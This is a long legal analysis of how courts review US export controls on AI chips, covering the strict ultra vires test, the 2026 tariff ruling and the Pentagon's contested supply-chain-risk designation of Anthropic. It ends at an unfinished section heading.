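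A company that BIS lists without warning or much explanation might have a better due process claim. Moloney notes that Chinese companies have hired American law firms to make such claims. Changji's complaint included one, but the D.C. Circuit did not rule on it because the company's request for an injunction did not rely on it. A foreign company may also lack the right to bring a due process claim. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court said that foreigners outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution. A Chinese buyer would have a stronger case if it had property or a subsidiary in the United States.

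### Attacking a rule as a defendant

A company can sue over an order directly, as Legion LegalTech did over the June 2026 order cutting foreign access to two Anthropic models. A person charged with breaking an export rule can instead argue that the rule was invalid, so breaking it was no crime. Section 703 of the APA normally confirms that courts can review an agency's action during a prosecution, but ECRA exempts export controls from that section and from the APA's other judicial review provisions.

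Older cases offer some support for the defense. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court let Congress bar this defense in prosecutions for violating wartime price controls, but Congress had set up a special court where sellers could challenge the controls first. ECRA provides no such court. In *Estep v. United States* (1946), the Court let a man charged with refusing military service argue that his draft board had exceeded its authority, even though Congress had declared the board's decisions final.

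It is unclear how closely a judge would examine an export rule in such a case. The D.C. Circuit justified its strict test partly by noting that ultra vires plaintiffs seek relief Congress has not authorized. In a prosecution the government brings the case, so a defendant could argue that the court should interpret ECRA in the ordinary way. But *Estep* allowed only a narrow inquiry into whether the draft board had any factual basis for its decision.

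In *United States of America v. Bence Horvath*, prosecutors accused a businessman of trying to send American radios to Russia without a license. All four charges, including smuggling and money laundering, depended on the same license requirement. Horvath argued that exemptions covered his shipment but did not challenge the rule itself. In February 2025, the US District Court for the District of Columbia refused to dismiss the case, partly because Horvath had allegedly told a supplier in a related deal that the radios were for the Moscow police.

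AI-chip defendants have had several chances to go further:

- In New York, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men over a $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia-powered servers to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, as Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports. When the US Department of Justice announced the charges, the third man was a fugitive.
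- In Florida, the US Department of Justice charged a group with exporting Nvidia chips to China, lying about the destination and taking more than $3.89 million from China to pay for it.
- In California, agents arrested the owner of a technology company on October 1, 2026, over servers worth more than $300 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

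In public accounts of these cases, no defendant has argued that BIS lacked the power to control the chips, though one could have filed such a motion without it being reported.

The closest thing to such a challenge came in Houston, where two businessmen face charges over $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. A third man, Hsu, and his company have pleaded guilty. Hours after prosecutors made the case public in December 2025, President Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to vetted Chinese customers, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Lawyers for one defendant asked for records of the President's dealings with Nvidia and China, saying the records might prove their client's innocence. Prosecutors answered that the chips still needed a license at the time of the alleged scheme.

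In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered the government to hand over nonpublic White House communications and indicated that he would otherwise dismiss the case. On June 15 he withdrew the order and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). Even if the defense had obtained the records, it would have argued about how the government applied its chip policy, not whether ECRA authorized the rule.

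Defendants may have good reasons to avoid the larger argument. ECRA directs the Secretary to keep a list of controlled items, and chips with military uses are obvious candidates for it. The crime also requires willfulness, so a defendant usually has more to gain by disputing what he knew.

### Secret evidence

In October 2020 BIS adopted a procedure for giving classified information to a court reviewing "any agency action under the EAR". According to BIS's summary of the rule, quoted in Visual Compliance (2020), the government may submit the material *ex parte* and *in camera*, so the judge reads it in private and the other side does not see it. The rule gives nobody a right to sue, but BIS evidently expected some cases to reach judges despite ECRA.

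Secret evidence should rarely decide an ultra vires claim, because judges do not weigh the facts behind the agency's decision. It could matter much more in a claim under the Due Process Clause, where a judge might read the classified reasons for a listing and find them convincing without the company ever getting a chance to answer them.

### One mistake under two kinds of review

Suppose BIS puts a Singapore cloud company on the Entity List for renting out Nvidia chips at lower prices than its American competitors. BIS has no evidence that the company helps any foreign military or diverts chips. It reasons that ECRA treats American technological leadership as a national security need, and that the catch-all clause lets it protect that leadership from cheap competition.

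Suppose also that this is a misreading. ECRA declares a policy of using export controls "only to the extent necessary" to limit foreign military potential, significantly further foreign policy or meet international obligations. On the best reading, protecting American companies from a cheaper rival does none of these.

If the APA applied, the company could sue over the listing and ask the judge to interpret ECRA independently, as *Loper Bright* requires. The government would probably ask for deference because the case involves national security. But a judge who concluded that BIS had misread ECRA could set the listing aside, even if the question was close. The company could also win without a ruling on what ECRA means, by showing that BIS had no facts to support the listing under its own regulation.

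In an ultra vires case, the company would have to identify a specific prohibition that BIS violated. The phrase "only to the extent necessary" appears in a statement of policy and does not mention competition. BIS would cite the act's language on technological leadership and, as in *Esquel*, the catch-all clause. The judge could believe BIS was wrong and still rule for it because the error was not plain enough. The missing evidence would not help the company either.

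Suppose ECRA also said, "The Secretary shall not list a foreign person in order to protect American companies from competition." BIS would have violated a clear command for a reason it openly gave, and the company should win. But if BIS had falsely claimed that the company was diverting chips to China's military, the company would have to prove that the claim was a pretext, which is the kind of factual dispute the D.C. Circuit declined to take up in *Esquel*.

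## The 2026 tariff ruling and whether national security preserves deference after Loper Bright

Under the strict test for ultra vires claims, a judge can rule for BIS without deciding what ECRA means. The judge may have to interpret the statute in other cases, such as when a company is defending against a criminal charge or a suit to collect a fine. The Supreme Court has never said how much weight the government's reading of ECRA should get in those cases. In February 2026, however, it interpreted a related security statute in a case about tariffs.

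### Why the tariffs failed

In 2025 President Trump declared two national emergencies, one over illegal drugs and one over trade deficits, and imposed tariffs in response under IEEPA, the emergency-powers law that had supported export controls before ECRA. Most Canadian and Mexican goods faced a 25 percent tariff, and goods from all trading partners faced at least 10 percent. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods was 145 percent. Seven small businesses and twelve states sued. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

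Once the President has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat, IEEPA lets him "regulate" the "importation or exportation" of property in which a foreigner has an interest. The government argued that a tariff is one way of regulating imports. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, rejected this argument mainly because of how Congress writes laws. The government could not name any federal statute in which the power to regulate includes the power to tax. When Congress does let presidents set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and adds limits. One such law caps a surcharge at 15 percent and 150 days. No earlier president had used IEEPA, which Congress passed in 1977, to impose tariffs.

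Roberts also pointed out that the same provision applies "regulate" to exports as well as imports. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so if "regulate" included taxing, part of IEEPA would be unconstitutional.

Justice Elena Kagan made the argument from the surrounding words by counting the powers IEEPA could grant. The statute lists nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of transaction, which combine into 99 possible powers. By her count, 98 of them let the President restrict or control foreign commerce without raising any money, and the power to impose tariffs would be the only exception.

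Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought it odd that a president could stop all imports from China under IEEPA but could not charge a $1 tariff on them. He also cited an appeals court decision upholding President Nixon's 10 percent tariff of 1971 under identical words in IEEPA's predecessor, and a unanimous 1976 Supreme Court decision letting President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a law that allowed him to "adjust the imports" of a product. Roberts replied that tariffs differ in kind from import bans because they take money from Americans for the Treasury, and that one decision by a specialized lower court had not settled what "regulate" meant.

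For export controls, how the justices reached their answers matters more than the result. The majority did not question Trump's findings that drugs and trade deficits were emergencies. It decided only what "regulate" means, and it did so without deferring to his interpretation. The dissenters also interpreted the statute for themselves, though they agreed with Trump's reading. Roberts closed by disclaiming any "special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs". He wrote that the Court was performing the role that Article III of the Constitution gives to judges, and he did not rely on the APA for that role.

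### The major questions doctrine in foreign affairs

Roberts also relied on the *major questions doctrine*, in a part of his opinion that only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined. Under this doctrine, the executive branch needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance. The Court had used it to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people. The economic stakes of the tariffs were larger still, as the government itself cited projections that they would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and support trade deals worth $15 trillion.

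The government asked for an exception for foreign affairs. Roberts refused one for tariffs, because the government had conceded that the President has no tariff power of his own in peacetime. He left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch on foreign affairs.

The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes a Court split into three camps:

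| Justices | Were the tariffs lawful? | Does the major questions doctrine apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Yes, at least to tariffs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | No need for it, because ordinary interpretation gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | No, because this is a foreign affairs case (and IEEPA is clear enough anyway) |

Kavanaugh had begun arguing for an exception the year before, in a concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). That case was about fees that subsidize telephone and internet service, so his remarks on national security did not affect the outcome. He argued that the doctrine is partly an estimate of what Congress meant. Congress seldom uses vague words to grant a huge power over domestic policy, he reasoned, but it often does so deliberately in national security because it cannot predict the threats a president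 will face.

Kavanaugh's tariff dissent also argued from the separation of powers. The major questions doctrine helps keep Congress from giving away its power to make law, but the Court has long let Congress give presidents more discretion abroad than at home. He also found no earlier case in which the Court had applied the doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), for example, the controlling opinion allowed the military to detain an American citizen captured with the Taliban, under a law that authorized "force" but did not mention detention.

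Gorsuch answered that in *Hamdi* the President was using his own power as commander in chief. He would relax the doctrine where a statute overlaps with a power the Constitution gives the President directly, and apply it normally where the President's authority comes only from Congress. Otherwise, he warned, a president could avoid the doctrine by finding a foreign purpose for almost anything. Climate change and pandemics cross borders, yet the Court had applied the doctrine to rules on both. Kavanaugh objected that Gorsuch's test would produce chaos because nobody has a settled definition of the President's "inherent" or "independent" powers.

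Export controls are a hard case for Gorsuch's test. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. When the old export statute lapsed, presidents turned to IEEPA to keep the controls in force, which suggests they thought they needed a statute. The government could reply that keeping military technology from an enemy is part of the commander in chief's job. That argument is stronger for chips going to a weapons program than for a limit on how many chips a commercial cloud company may buy.

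Thomas, writing only for himself, argued that the only power the Constitution stops Congress from delegating is the power to make rules that take away life, liberty or property. He said that trading with foreigners was a privilege at the founding, not a private right, so Congress could give the President all its power over foreign commerce. On that theory, a chip exporter could never win by arguing that Congress had given BIS too much discretion. Gorsuch replied that the founders regarded foreign trade as a matter for legislators, and quoted Alexander Hamilton on "the legislative power of regulating trade with foreign nations".

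When no line of reasoning has a majority, lower courts usually treat the narrowest ground that supports the result as binding. Kavanaugh doubted that Roberts's discussion of the major questions doctrine would be binding under that rule. By his count, at most three justices would apply the doctrine in foreign affairs, three do not accept it at all, and three would exempt foreign affairs from it. He called the issue "at least an open question".

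Even if Kavanaugh is right, the government could still lose. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson voted against the tariffs without using the doctrine, and they could read an export statute just as closely. Dreeben (2026), analyzing the ruling for Lawfare, finds that the justices agree that Congress should lead in some areas but disagree on when it should and how to reach that result.

### How ECRA's wording compares

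The government lost the tariff case because IEEPA does not mention tariffs, and it had to infer the power to impose them from a general verb. The power that BIS uses most is explicit under ECRA, which provides that the President "shall control" exports of items, including commodities, software and technology. A judge can therefore rely on the statute's text to find that BIS may stop a shipment of H200s to Shanghai.

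Nothing in the majority's reasoning in the tariff case casts doubt on an ordinary export ban, which raises no money. The parties accepted that IEEPA allows quotas and even complete embargoes on imports, and Kagan thought such limits fit naturally among the statute's other powers.

An ordinary chip control should also survive the major questions doctrine at full strength. Kavanaugh listed four things the Court has looked at in these cases:

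- *Whether the power is new.* Congress has authorized peacetime export controls since 1949.
- *How the government has read the statute before.* BIS and its predecessors have kept lists of controlled goods for decades, including electronics.
- *Whether the subject fits the agency's expertise.* Judging the military uses of commercial technology is the main purpose of the export control system.
- *Whether the power rests on an obscure or ancillary provision.* The power to control exports is the central provision of ECRA.

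A control on a new kind of item, such as model weights, is harder to defend when a court considers novelty and past practice. BIS could still answer that it has long controlled software and technical information, and that ECRA covers both by name.

BIS is most vulnerable to legal challenge when it relies on ECRA's catch-all clause, which helped it win *Esquel*. Both sides can cite the tariff ruling on this clause. Roberts distinguished the 1976 oil case partly because the statute there let the President "take such action" as "he deems necessary". He called that language sweeping and said IEEPA has nothing like it, but ECRA has similar wording, "any other action as is necessary".

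But there is a difference in wording. Under the oil statute, the President decides what is necessary. ECRA's clause does not say that the Secretary's opinion settles the matter, so a judge could decide whether an action really was necessary. Gorsuch also warned against finding extraordinary powers in "broad or general" language. A court that followed him might accept the catch-all clause as authority for a new reporting form, but not for a power that Congress usually grants separately and with limits, such as collecting money. (The 25 percent charge on H200 sales raises that issue.)

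If a court found that ECRA did not support a control, the President could try IEEPA, since it covers exports and the majority confirmed that it allows him to block and prohibit transactions. He would first have to declare an emergency or use an existing one. BIS would also lose its APA exemption, because IEEPA does not contain one. As Donohue notes, the Supreme Court has held that the President's own actions are outside the APA, so a challenger would normally sue the agency that carried out the order.

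### Loper Bright without section 706

*Loper Bright* concerned whether the government could make herring boats pay for the federal observers they had to carry. The majority relied on section 706 of the APA, which does not apply to export controls. Roberts observed that the section sets a deferential standard for reviewing an agency's policy choices and findings of fact, but not for reviewing its reading of a statute.

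The government's argument that *Loper Bright* does not bind judges in ECRA cases is narrowly correct. The majority held only that *Chevron* violated the APA. Justice Thomas wrote in a separate concurrence that it also violated the Constitution.

But the absence of section 706 does not require a judge to defer. The government would need some other basis for deference, and *Chevron* can no longer easily provide one. *Chevron* rested on a presumption that when Congress leaves a statute ambiguous, it wants the agency to resolve the ambiguity. In *Loper Bright* the Court called that presumption a fiction, because ambiguities often result from oversight or a failure to agree, and because courts are good at interpreting statutes. Those criticisms apply equally to a statute exempt from the APA.

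In *Loper Bright*, Roberts cited Article III and *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the Court declared it the duty of judges to say what the law is, before he reached the APA. He relied on Article III again in *Learning Resources*, a case about national security and foreign trade. After those two opinions, it would be surprising if the Court held that judges must accept BIS's reading of ECRA whenever it is reasonable.

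Some authority supports the other side. In *FedEx*, the D.C. Circuit gave the government extra deference because the case concerned national security. But *FedEx* came two years before *Loper Bright*, and it was an ultra vires case, where the government already had a large advantage. Still, the Supreme Court has not told lower courts to stop giving that kind of deference. The strict ultra vires test also remains intact, because it limits when a court may grant relief and does not depend on *Chevron*.

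In an ordinary case, courts can probably still apply an older, weaker form of respect from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), giving an agency's interpretation as much weight as its reasoning, thoroughness and consistency deserve. The Court decided *Skidmore* two years before Congress enacted the APA, so it does not depend on section 706, and *Loper Bright* left it in place. Under *Skidmore*, a court would give considerable weight to BIS's rule that carriers can owe civil penalties for violations they did not know about, because the government has held that position since the 1980s, but little weight to an interpretation that BIS adopted last month and might drop after the next round of diplomatic talks.

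*Loper Bright* also helps BIS because the Court recognized that some statutes deliberately leave a choice to an agency, for example by letting it define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". The judge must then find the limits of the agency's discretion and check that the agency stayed within them. ECRA contains many grants of this kind. Moloney quotes one from the Entity List provision, which covers foreign persons who "are determined to be a threat" to national security and foreign policy. A judge can independently conclude that Congress wanted the executive branch to make that determination.

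Under the APA, a court would then apply the arbitrary and capricious test to the agency's actions within those limits, but ECRA removes that step. *Loper Bright* may let a court decide where BIS's discretion ends, but within those limits BIS has far more freedom than an agency reviewed under the APA.

### Facts and predictions

Most of the cases that the government cites for deference in national security are not about what a statute means. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), prosecutors charged an arms company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia, which was at war with Paraguay. Congress had let the President ban such sales if he found that a ban might help restore peace. The Supreme Court upheld the law and wrote that presidents need more freedom from statutory restriction in foreign affairs than at home. But the company disputed whether Congress could give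 the President that choice, not whether the statute covered machine guns.

Gorsuch read *Curtiss-Wright* narrowly in the tariff case. The statute in *Curtiss-Wright* applied to one class of goods and two countries, and the President had to consult other governments in the Americas before he acted. ECRA applies to most of the world and nearly any kind of product, but it states the purposes that controls must serve, which should be enough under the lenient test that courts now use for delegation.

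In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court deferred to the Navy's prediction about a security risk. The Navy had denied a security clearance to Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, and he lost his job. The Court held that a federal employment board could not second-guess the denial, because deciding whether someone might betray secrets requires judgment that outsiders lack. It added that courts are traditionally reluctant to intrude on military and security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". A court must therefore read the relevant statute to decide whether that exception applies.

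*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) comes closest to supporting deference on questions of law. A statute lets the President keep out foreigners whenever he "finds" that their entry would harm the country's interests. By five votes to four, the Court upheld Trump's restrictions on travelers from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the statute "exudes deference to the President in every clause". But he based that deference on the words Congress had used, and he then considered whether the restrictions conflicted with other parts of immigration law.

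In a dispute over H200s, a judge will almost certainly accept the government's prediction about whether ten thousand of them would help China's military. Setting the ceiling for case-by-case review at a TPP of 21,000 is a policy choice that Congress left to BIS. But if BIS ordered Nvidia to sell chips to American startups at a discount, and no chip was going to leave the country, the court would have to decide whether a domestic sale is an "export". Intelligence reports would not help it answer that question, because it concerns the meaning of a word.

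In real disputes, legal and factual questions are often hard to separate. If a statute requires a "threat", the government may say it has found one, and the company may say the government is using the word too loosely. The more general the statutory word, the more easily officials can present a legal claim as a finding of fact. This is a reason to expect BIS to win most cases, even before judges who give its legal views no special weight.

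### A sanctions case that the government lost

The clearest test of *Loper Bright* in a security case so far is the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). Tornado Cash is software that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. In 2022 the Treasury Department sanctioned Tornado Cash under IEEPA after finding that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued under the APA.

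IEEPA lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Some of Tornado Cash's code ran on a public network in a form that nobody, including its authors, could change or remove. The court cited *Loper Bright*, interpreted "property" for itself, and concluded that this code did not qualify because no one could own it, control it or keep others from using it. North Korean hackers could keep using it despite the sanctions. The court accepted that the Treasury had a real security concern, but held that updating the 1977 statute for new technology was Congress's job. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

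The decision is good evidence that a court will still read a statute closely when the government cites a threat from North Korea. It is weaker evidence about ECRA, because the users could sue under the APA, so section 706 applied, and because judges often interpret the term "property". The government also had a delegation argument, since IEEPA lets the President issue regulations "prescribing definitions" and the Treasury had defined property broadly. But the Fifth Circuit held that the code fell outside even the Treasury's definition, so the case does not show how a court would rule if an agency defined a statutory term to cover the specific new technology it wanted to regulate.

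Kavanaugh's approach in *Consumers' Research* offers the government a way to win such cases without deference to an agency's reading. Judges would assume that Congress meant to give the President "substantial authority and flexibility" in national security, then find the best reading of the statute with that assumption in mind. A judge could use her own judgment, as *Loper Bright* requires, and still read ECRA about as broadly as BIS does.

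The assumption that Congress wanted flexibility is easier to defend for some provisions than for others. Congress probably wanted BIS to be able to add a dangerous new chip to the control list without a new statute. But ECRA also contains limits that members of Congress had to bargain for, such as the policy of using controls only to the extent necessary. A judge who always assumes flexibility would give those limits too little effect. Kavanaugh partly agrees, since he accepts that courts should enforce the limits of a foreign affairs statute that Congress has written narrowly.

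### What scholars expect

Moloney thinks BIS will usually win on the meaning of "national security" even without *Chevron*. The purposes listed in ECRA extend beyond weapons and terrorism to human rights, democracy, and leadership in science and engineering. A judge who reads the whole list may well decide that Congress understood security broadly. The best reply is Changji's argument in *Esquel* that the Entity List provision refers to only one paragraph of those purposes. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument under the strict ultra vires test, but a judge in an ordinary case would only need to find the narrower reading better to accept it.

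Donohue sees *Loper Bright* as part of a longer trend in which courts have become less willing to defer on national security. She considers the decision consistent with the APA's standards of review but cautions against overstating its immediate impact. Congress has sometimes written similar standards into security laws. For example, a group that the State Department designates as a foreign terrorist organization can challenge the designation in court, and judges must set it aside if it is arbitrary or exceeds the statute.

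Her examples also show why export controls may not follow the trend. Most of her evidence comes from programs where the APA or a copy of its standards applies. A terrorist organization has a clearer right to judicial review of its designation than a Chinese cloud company has of its place on the Entity List. A court could treat that difference as a decision by Congress to keep judges out of export policy. It could also conclude that Congress must be much more explicit to limit judges' usual role, as the Supreme Court did with constitutional claims in *Webster*.

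Both sides in the tariff case drew on Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith's *Foreign Affairs, Nondelegation, and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2024). Bradley and Goldsmith think the major questions doctrine should have less force in foreign affairs, because Congress has good reasons to write foreign affairs statutes broadly and presidents have used them that way since the founding. Kavanaugh quoted them repeatedly, while Gorsuch quoted their statement that IEEPA has no obvious connection to any independent power of the President. Their emphasis on history helps BIS defend its chip controls, since the government has controlled exports of advanced electronics for decades, but it helps less with a form of control that no earlier president tried.

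*Skidmore* strengthens Moloney's case for BIS to explain its Entity List decisions more fully. Nobody can sue under the APA over a thin explanation, but if a defendant later persuades a judge to interpret the statute in the ordinary way, the weight of BIS's view will depend on how well BIS explained it. If BIS has published only a conclusion, it will have to rely on arguments its lawyers wrote after the lawsuit began, which judges usually give little weight.

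## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic: a security decision that courts could review

BIS rarely has to show a court why it restricted a company. In early 2026, the Department of War (the Department of Defense's name for itself since September 2025) named Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, a national security risk, and had to justify the decision in court. The department had acted under procurement law, which has no exemption like ECRA's. Two courts examined its reasons, and Anthropic won in one and lost in the other.

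### From a contract dispute to a security finding

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers always forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

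That fall the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the designation and that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal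 determination on March 3.

Hegseth invoked two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 lets him keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those that control weapons or handle intelligence. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" such a system. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product.

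Challenges under the two statutes also go to different courts, which is why Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that under the 2018 act, a company has 60 days after receiving notice to petition the D.C. Circuit. No other court may hear that challenge. Section 3252 has no such provision, so Anthropic used the APA to contest that designation in a federal district court in California.

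The 2018 act's standards for review closely follow the APA's. The D.C. Circuit must set aside an exclusion that is arbitrary and capricious, exceeds the statute, skips a required procedure, violates the Constitution or lacks substantial support in the record. The government may show the judges classified material in private. Congress therefore did not think that secret evidence made ordinary review impossible when it passed this law in December 2018, four months after ECRA.

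### The D.C. Circuit refuses a pause

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They weighed it against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI technology "during an active military conflict". They still agreed to decide the case quickly.

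The government had also argued that the 2018 act gave the court no power to suspend a designation. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* notes that the court did not rule on this argument. The article also objects that suspending the designation would not have forced the military to use Claude.

If an exporter sought emergency relief, a court would likewise weigh the exporter's financial losses against national security. The exporter would also have to show that it was likely to win, and Changji's request in *Esquel* failed because it did not show this.

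### What the record contained

In an APA case, the agency must give the court its administrative record, meaning the material its officials considered when making the decision. The agency must defend the decision on the reasons it had at the time. Lin called the department's record "slim" because its entire rationale came from one four-page memorandum. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the memorandum on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the outcome.

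Michael's main concern was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, but the record contained no explanation of how it could. Anthropic submitted sworn evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government did not dispute this. It instead cited the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model.

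The remaining issue was trust. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grew further when the company began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The record also showed that the department had skipped required steps. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell congressional committees which ones he considered. Hegseth made the finding, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to the committees contained any discussion of alternatives. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one instead.

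Lin also admitted an email from outside the record. In it, Michael told Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal determination, that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract.

### The California judgment

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her rulings under the APA were as follows:

- *The statute.* Section 3252 is about covert acts such as hidden malicious code. Openly refusing a contract term does not make a supplier an adversary.
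- *Procedure.* The skipped steps were not harmless, because Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.
- *Reasons.* The designation was arbitrary and capricious. The department's explanation was implausible, ran against the evidence and appeared to be a pretext.
- *The contractor ban.* The government conceded that no statute let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing business with Anthropic.
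- *Other agencies.* Eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and State Departments, had imposed a sanction without legal authority when they cut off Anthropic on Trump's order.

Two constitutional claims also succeeded. The First Amendment retaliation claim required Anthropic to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions. Lin pointed to Hegseth's post, which attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and to Michael's complaints about the press. The government replied that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without punishment and faced action only when it refused a contract term. But the government had also told the court that the danger of hidden changes existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin concluded that signing the contract would not have spared the company.

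Under the Due Process Clause, Anthropic had to show both damage to its reputation and the loss of a legal right, in this case the right to compete for government work. Lin held that because the department had shown no emergency, it should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before designating it. She relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, decided nine days earlier, in which the D.C. Circuit required similar notice before the department labeled a firm a "Chinese military company".

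In *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors and left the label in place while the department reconsidered. Lin instead set aside Anthropic's designation because it also violated section 3252 itself. Her decision did not require the department to buy Claude or keep its existing contracts.

Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order was ultra vires. Lin held that Anthropic's passing citations to a few procurement statutes did not show that the President clearly lacked the power to issue the order.

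The government had appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The case for deference

At oral argument in the D.C. Circuit on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The two judges upheld the section 4713 designation on September 25, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

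Katsas, who had also written the opinion in *Esquel*, held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior "with noble intentions", but found that the act's definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that it could still shape each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

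The government's case rests partly on the limits of testing. A buyer can inspect a machine part fairly thoroughly, but nobody can test a model on every prompt it might receive in a war. The department therefore depends on the developer's good faith more than it would with most suppliers. If it waits for proof of sabotage, that proof may come only when an operation fails. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court left predictions of this kind to the executive.

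The department also had some reason to worry about this supplier. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The company suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Lin found no sign that it had tried to stop the use, but a commander could still reasonably dislike being unsure whether it would try to stop a future one.

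Canceling the department's own contracts might not have solved the problem, because other contractors had built Claude into their products. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than slowly investigate each contractor's uses. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the designation, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but he thinks she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

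These are strong reasons for the military to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) did not dispute it could do, but weaker reasons for calling the company a security threat. The department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months and kept negotiating for more. The department could answer that an army sometimes needs a product whose maker it distrusts. But courts defer to officials' predictions because they assume the officials actually made them, and Lin had good evidence that Hegseth chose the result before anyone had assessed the risk.

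Henderson read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deception. She warned that under the majority's reading any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) raises a related worry about uncertainty for contractors. (CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.)

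The two courts' interpretations of the statutes are compatible. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which has the narrower definition. The constitutional rulings are much harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. It also held that the need for speed justified giving notice afterward. The department had sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to change his mind.

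### If it had been an export control

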